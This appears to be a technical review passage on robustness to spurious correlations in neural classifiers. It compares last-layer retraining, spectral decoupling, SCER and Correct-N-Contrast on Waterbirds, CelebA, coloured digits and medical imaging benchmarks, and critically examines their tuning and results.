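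Fine-tuning the features raises worst-group accuracy more on CelebA and MultiNLI than on Waterbirds. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.1% with the pretrained features and 88.3% after fine-tuning. For BERT on MultiNLI, Izmailov and colleagues got 37.4% with the pretrained features and 73.8% after fine-tuning. The CelebA and MultiNLI sweeps are therefore better evidence about features than the Waterbirds sweep.

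The result also depends on how the new head is fitted. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, removing the ℓ1 penalty lowered DFR's worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. LaBonte and colleagues trained the head in small batches instead and found that ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties performed similarly. Small differences in refitted accuracy between papers are therefore weak evidence about the features.

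A refitted head can also keep using the spurious cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases in their data show a coloured patch on the skin, while none of the original malignant cases do. The new head gave zero weight to 96% of the features, including some that responded mainly to the patches. But it kept others that responded to the lesion when no patch was present and to the patch when there was one. Changing the weight on such a feature cannot separate the two cues. The evidence comes from heat maps of a few features, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate.

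On the skin photographs, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by about 13 points, not 21, and part of the change looks like a shift towards predicting "malignant".

*Complexity Matters* (2024) supports the view that refitting mainly reduces the use of spurious features without removing them. It finds that refitting lowers the head's reliance on the "spurious subnetwork", the part of a network that computes the spurious feature. When the spurious correlation was strong, this subnetwork kept large weights in the hidden layers even after long training.

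The opposite problem occurs when the network discards core information before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, let the new head select from the features of every layer. Compared with ordinary DFR, this raised worst-group accuracy from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, a medical image dataset, but lowered it from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The HAM10000 gain is no larger than the spread between runs, but the CelebA gain suggests that earlier layers contain some useful information that the final features lack. Two networks could therefore differ in their last-layer scores even if their earlier layers had learned the core feature equally well.

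Extreme correlations can damage the final features more severely. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on coloured digits and refitted its head. Worst-group accuracy with the new head was 93.8% when colour matched the class in 80% of the training images, and 77.3% when it always matched. In the latter case, the original head had scored zero, but the features still contained much of the information about the digit's shape, though clearly less than in the 80% case.

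### The missing test of feature penalties

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have applied this test to features trained with ElRep or ERM-NU. Izmailov and colleagues studied weight decay and early stopping, and suggested other regularisation methods for future work.

The test would be most useful on CelebA, where ElRep's worst-group accuracy was 52.6% and the head penalty's was 44.8%. If new heads brought both to the same level, ElRep's lead would have come from the head, even though its penalties act on the features. If ElRep stayed ahead, its penalties would have made hair colour easier to recover from the features. The experiments with a strong rank penalty on coloured digits suggest that ElRep could also fall behind, if its penalties had removed core information that no new head can restore.

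Either way, the head probably limits both methods more than the features do. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, ERM with a refitted head reached 89.4% on CelebA. That is almost 37 points above ElRep with its original head, though the refit used group labels to balance the data. Running the test on Wen and colleagues' networks would only require fitting a few logistic regressions on the validation set.

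## Do penalties on the outputs or on known spurious directions work better than general norm penalties?

They can, but the largest gains also depended on extra information about classes or groups. A penalty on the class scores removes weight decay's bias toward strong features, and a network can't lower it by scaling the head and the features in opposite directions. On CelebA, a version of this penalty reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.2%, compared with 40.4% for ordinary training (ERM), but its four settings were tuned for the worst group. SCER, a penalty on known spurious directions, beat a strong version of group DRO by about 1 point on Waterbirds and CelebA.

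### How a strong feature starves a weaker one

*Gradient Starvation* traces the problem to the shape of the usual classification loss. For an example with margin m, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The size of its slope is 1/(1 + e^m), which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4.

Suppose the water alone gives an image of a waterbird on water a margin of 4. The image's gradient for learning the bird is then less than a twentieth of its original size. Images with mismatched backgrounds still produce large gradients, but they make up only 5% of Waterbirds, so the stronger background feature "starves" the weaker bird feature of gradient.

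In a small experiment, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two curved clusters of points. Shifting the points slightly allowed a straight line to separate them, though only by a narrow margin. The network then used the horizontal axis and ignored the vertical one. Weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser didn't change this, but a penalty on the network's output scores produced a curved boundary with a wider margin.

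### Why a score penalty removes the effect of strength

The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the weight-decay term (λ/2)‖θ‖², where θ contains all the network's weights, with (λ/2)‖ŷ‖², where ŷ contains the network's scores for the training examples. The analysis uses a linearised network, which approximates a very wide network whose scores change almost linearly with its weights.

1. Multiply each score by its label (+1 or −1) to get the margins m. In the linearised model, m = USVᵀθ, where USVᵀ is a singular value decomposition. Each singular value sⱼ is the strength of one direction in which the margins can change.
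2. Let zⱼ be direction j's contribution, so that z = SVᵀθ and m = Uz.
3. Weight decay then penalises Σⱼ zⱼ²/sⱼ², so a strong direction is cheap to use. This is the same preference as the head penalty's, but it now covers every weight in the network.
4. The score penalty is Σⱼ zⱼ², because U doesn't change lengths. The strengths have cancelled.

The effect on the gradients follows. Let αᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)) be the slope that remains on example i. At the optimum, the two penalties give

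weight decay: mᵢ = (1/λ) Σₖ (US²Uᵀ)ᵢₖ αₖ

score penalty: mᵢ = αᵢ/λ

Under weight decay, each example's margin depends on the slopes of the others, through the strengths in S². Under the score penalty, it depends only on the example's own slope. Every example solves the same equation, so all margins are equal, including those of waterbirds on land. (This assumes that the model can give the training examples any scores at all.)

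*Gradient Starvation* illustrates the difference with two examples and two directions. The first direction helps both examples, while the second helps one and hurts the other. The first direction's strength varies from 2 to 6, and the second's is 2. With λ = 1, the contributions are as follows.

| Penalty | Strengths 2 and 2 | Strengths 6 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1.46 and 0.21 | 3.62 and 0.16 |
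| Score penalty | 0.56 and 0.08 | 0.56 and 0.08 |

The paper proves that, for two slightly coupled directions of unequal strength, strengthening the first lowers the contribution of the second under weight decay. The drop is about a quarter. Under the score penalty, the ratio stays at 7 to 1.

As described earlier, training can lower a penalty on only the features or only the head by shrinking that part and enlarging the other to compensate. This rescaling doesn't lower the score penalty, because it leaves the scores unchanged.

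Equal margins don't guarantee that the network uses the core feature, however, because it could still rely on the background and memorise the exceptions.

For a linear head on centred features, the score penalty is equivalent to combining whitening with an ℓ2 penalty, which Holstege and colleagues tested. In the earlier two-cue example, it therefore shares whitening's weakness of following the spurious cue whenever that cue is more predictive.

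### Results on coloured digits and CelebA

The coloured-digit task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Colour matches the label in 90% of one set of training images, 80% of another, and 10% of the test images. Invariant risk minimisation trains a classifier to be optimal in both training sets, so it requires a record of which set each image came from. The table gives accuracy in percentages.

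| Training method | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.1 | 23.7 |
| Score penalty | 70.0 | 68.4 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.5 | 67.1 |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The gain of 44.7 points is over an ERM network with no weight decay, so it doesn't compare the score penalty with weight decay. A bigger problem is that the researchers chose the settings using the test images. This is usual for this task, but *Gradient Starvation* warns that it isn't valid in general.

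Validation on data like the training data would probably have rejected the chosen settings. Colour predicts about 85% of the training labels and the digit's shape only 75%, so a classifier that uses only colour would beat a network that scores 70%. The linear two-cue model doesn't explain the result, since a classifier trained with a score penalty in that model would still follow colour, the more predictive cue.

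Another test showed that the penalised network had still learned colour. On images with colour but no digit, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ERM network, while a network that ignored colour would have scored about 50%. The ERM network was almost certain of its colour-based answers, but the penalised network was much less confident, which allowed shape to outweigh colour when a digit was present.

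On CelebA, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 ten times per method.

| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 40.4 | 94.6 |
| Score penalty with class-specific settings | 83.2 | 91.6 |
| Group DRO | 87.8 | 91.8 |

This version of the penalty, (λ/2)‖ŷ − γ‖², pulls scores towards a target γ instead of zero. Each class has its own λ and γ, and the four values were chosen for the best worst-group performance. Tuning therefore used group labels, although the loss does not need them.

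The class-specific settings also make the gain harder to interpret. The selected λ was 0.088 for people without blond hair and 0.012 for blond people, so confident "not blond" scores were penalised about seven times as strongly as confident "blond" scores. As with ElRep, part of the gain may come from the model predicting "blond" more often.

### Score penalty against weight decay in medical images

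Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, compared the score penalty with weight decay. They trained five networks with a weight decay of 0.0001 on the whole network, and five with the score penalty and no weight decay.

In the first test, the networks had to recognise cancer in images of prostate tissue. The researchers cut small squares out of 25% of the benign training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones, so the squares were correlated with the benign label. In the test set, every cancerous image had squares and no benign image did. The researchers trained the control networks with squares in every image.

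| Training | Accuracy | Cancerous images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 75.2% | 52.3% |
| Score penalty with class-specific settings | 83.7% | 71.5% |
| Weight decay, squares in every image | 87.5% | 83.2% |

The score penalty's apparent clear advantage may be overstated because the researchers tuned its four settings on the test set. Small changes to those settings removed much of the gain, and the plain version with a target of zero didn't help.

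A shift in the threshold between the classes could again account for much of the gain. If the test classes are balanced, accuracy on benign images would have fallen from about 98% to 96%. If the scores of both classes also follow normal distributions with the same spread, moving the weight-decay networks' threshold enough to cause the same fall would raise the share of cancerous images recognised from 52% to about 65%. Under these assumptions, the best threshold for those networks would give an overall accuracy of about 86%, slightly above the score penalty's result.

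The evidence from other hospitals and scanners is better, because there Pohjonen and colleagues used the plain penalty and tuned it on ordinary validation images. As the test data moved further from the training data, the score penalty's advantage over weight decay grew from 0.35 to 1.0, 3.6 and 9.5 percentage points. The 9.5-point gap was on data from a different medical centre. Correcting the colour of the tissue stains raised the weight-decay networks' accuracy there by 7.5 points, so much of the gap probably reflects sensitivity to staining. The researchers tried several strengths of the score penalty but only one of weight decay, which may have favoured the score penalty.

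The score penalty did not prevent a shortcut in detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The researchers first trained networks on positive and negative cases from the same hospitals, then added many negative cases from another hospital, so that the source of an image became a cue. Adding these cases lowered the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one on external images, by 0.065 with weight decay and 0.067 with the score penalty. The results don't show which method was better overall, because the text says the score penalty had higher values, but the printed numbers are higher for weight decay (0.812 against 0.778 before the extra cases).

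### SCER: penalising a known spurious direction

None of the penalties so far contains any information about which features are spurious. SCER, the method that Park, Kim and colleagues compared with ElRep, gets this information from group labels. It computes the average feature vector of each group and takes two kinds of difference:

- **The spurious direction** is the difference between backgrounds within a class, such as waterbirds on water minus waterbirds on land, averaged over the classes.
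- **The core direction** is the difference between classes on the same background, averaged over the backgrounds.

The theory assumes that each group's features follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, and that groups with mismatched backgrounds are almost absent from training. Let c be the change in score between the two classes on the same background, and let b be the change between the two backgrounds within a class. Both are measured in standard deviations of the score within a group. The worst-group error is then

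Φ((b − c)/2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This applies in the usual case, where the background pushes mismatched examples towards the wrong class. If c = 3 and b = 1, for example, the error is 15.9% in the mismatched groups and 2.3% in the others. With b = 0, it would be 6.7% in every group.

SCER adds these two quantities to group DRO's loss:

group DRO loss + λ_spur × b − λ_core × c.

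Park, Kim and colleagues write each quantity in SCER as a correlation times a length, but the length cancels, leaving the change in score divided by its spread. Rescaling the head or the features therefore doesn't change the SCER terms.

SCER's penalties can also miss reliance on the background in two-class tasks, at least in the formula as printed. The formula averages b and c over the classes' weight vectors, and ordinary two-class training moves the two vectors in opposite directions. If they are exact opposites, their terms cancel, however much the head relies on the background. Adding the same vector to both would then change the penalty without changing any prediction. Unless the code handles two-class tasks differently, the theorem doesn't fully explain SCER's results on them.

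The table compares worst-group accuracy with group DRO in two set-ups. The group DRO figures come from earlier papers, whose settings the researchers followed. CivilComments has 16 groups in the first set-up and four in the second.

| Dataset | Group DRO, first set-up | SCER, first set-up | Group DRO with early stopping, second set-up | SCER, second set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.6 | 91.2 | 90.7 | 91.7 |
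| CelebA | 89.0 | 91.4 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
| MultiNLI | 76.0 | 76.8 | 73.5 | 77.9 |
| CivilComments | 70.6 | 74.0 | 80.4 | 82.9 |

SCER does better in all eight comparisons, but on Waterbirds it leads group DRO by 12.6 points and the stronger baseline by only 1.0. Most of the 12.6-point lead is therefore due to group DRO's weak result.

SCER helped most when very few training examples contradicted the spurious cue. On coloured digits, its lead over group DRO was at most 0.5 points when colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images. The lead grew to 2.1 points at 95% and 17.3 points at 99%, where the smallest group had 138 of the 30,000 images. With one group missing, SCER scored 59.6% and group DRO 44.1%, because SCER can still estimate the spurious direction from the other class, while group DRO has no examples of the missing group to reweight.

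The ablation removes one or both of SCER's terms.

| Terms used | Coloured digits, 95% match | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (group DRO) | 70.7 ± 0.2 | 89.0 ± 0.7 |
| Spurious term only | 71.6 ± 0.6 | 91.1 ± 0.2 |
| Core term only | 71.6 ± 0.4 | 91.0 ± 0.2 |
| Both, best setting | 72.8 ± 0.3 | 91.4 ± 0.1 |

On the digits, each term helped a little and using both helped more. On CelebA, either term alone gave nearly all of the gain, and three other settings with both terms scored only 90.7% to 90.9%. The digits are the cleaner test, because the CelebA figure for group DRO appears to be the one copied from an earlier paper.

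SCER's benefit also depended on how it measures length. Replacing the spread of the scores with the ordinary length of the weight vector lowered worst-group accuracy on the digits from 72.8% to 70.0%, slightly below group DRO alone. This may be because the network can change a penalty on ordinary length by rescaling the features.

### Aligning features without training group labels

*Correct-N-Contrast* also makes features of the same class more alike across backgrounds, but it infers the background from a first network's predictions. That network is trained by ERM with strong regularisation and tends to classify by the spurious attribute. Its predictions matched the background 94.7% of the time on Waterbirds and gender 84.0% of the time on CelebA.

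A second network then trains by comparing images. If the starting image is a waterbird that the first network classified as a waterbird, probably because of the water, training pulls the image's features towards those of waterbirds that the first network misclassified as landbirds, which are mostly on land. It also pushes them away from those of landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, which are mostly on water.

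A theorem in the paper limits how far the worst group's loss in a class can exceed the class's average loss. Apart from a sampling error, the gap is at most a constant times

(largest singular value of the head) × (average distance between features of the same class in different groups).

The bound depends on a product, so a head penalty doesn't tighten it if the features grow to compensate. Shrinking all the features doesn't help either, because it also brings the classes closer together. Reducing the distance between groups of the same class helps, as long as the classes stay apart.

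The sampling experiment shows how much the inferred attribute contributes. When the researchers chose comparisons by class alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.3%, about the same as ERM's 62.6%. Also using the first network's predictions raised it to 88.5% on Waterbirds, and from 61.5% to 88.8% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the method therefore had to compare examples that differed in the spurious attribute, because making features of the same class more alike did not improve on ERM.

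### What each method has to know

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA for each method and a baseline from the same paper. The set-ups differ, so the methods can't be ranked by comparing rows.

| Method | Group labels in the training loss | Baseline | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head penalty | none | ERM, 45.0 | 44.8 |
| ElRep | none | ERM, 45.0 | 52.6 |
| Score penalty with class-specific settings | none | ERM, 40.4 | 83.2 |
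| *Correct-N-Contrast* | none (inferred from a first network) | ERM, 47.7 | 88.8 |
| *Correct-N-Contrast* with true labels | all training examples | group DRO, 88.9 | 89.2 |
| SCER, second set-up | all training examples | group DRO, 90.6 | 91.9 |

The gains in the last two rows look small because group DRO already uses the same labels, so penalising or aligning the features adds little on CelebA.

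Some methods with no group labels in their loss still used them for tuning or early stopping, including ElRep, the head penalty and the CelebA version of the score penalty. The whitening experiments and the prostate experiments with the plain score penalty used no group labels in training or tuning.

Inferring the groups is a compromise that works better when the guesses are accurate. In a test on coloured digits, *Correct-N-Contrast* reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.6% using the true attribute labels. Replacing each label at random with a probability of 10% lowered that accuracy to 61.3%.

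Park, Kim and colleagues found a smaller loss when they trained SCER on inferred groups. When over 95% of the inferred groups were right, average accuracy on digits with reversed colours was 72.6% for SCER and 68.2% for group DRO, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. When about 70% were right, SCER scored 65.1% and group DRO 54.6%, which suggests that SCER tolerates wrong group labels better.
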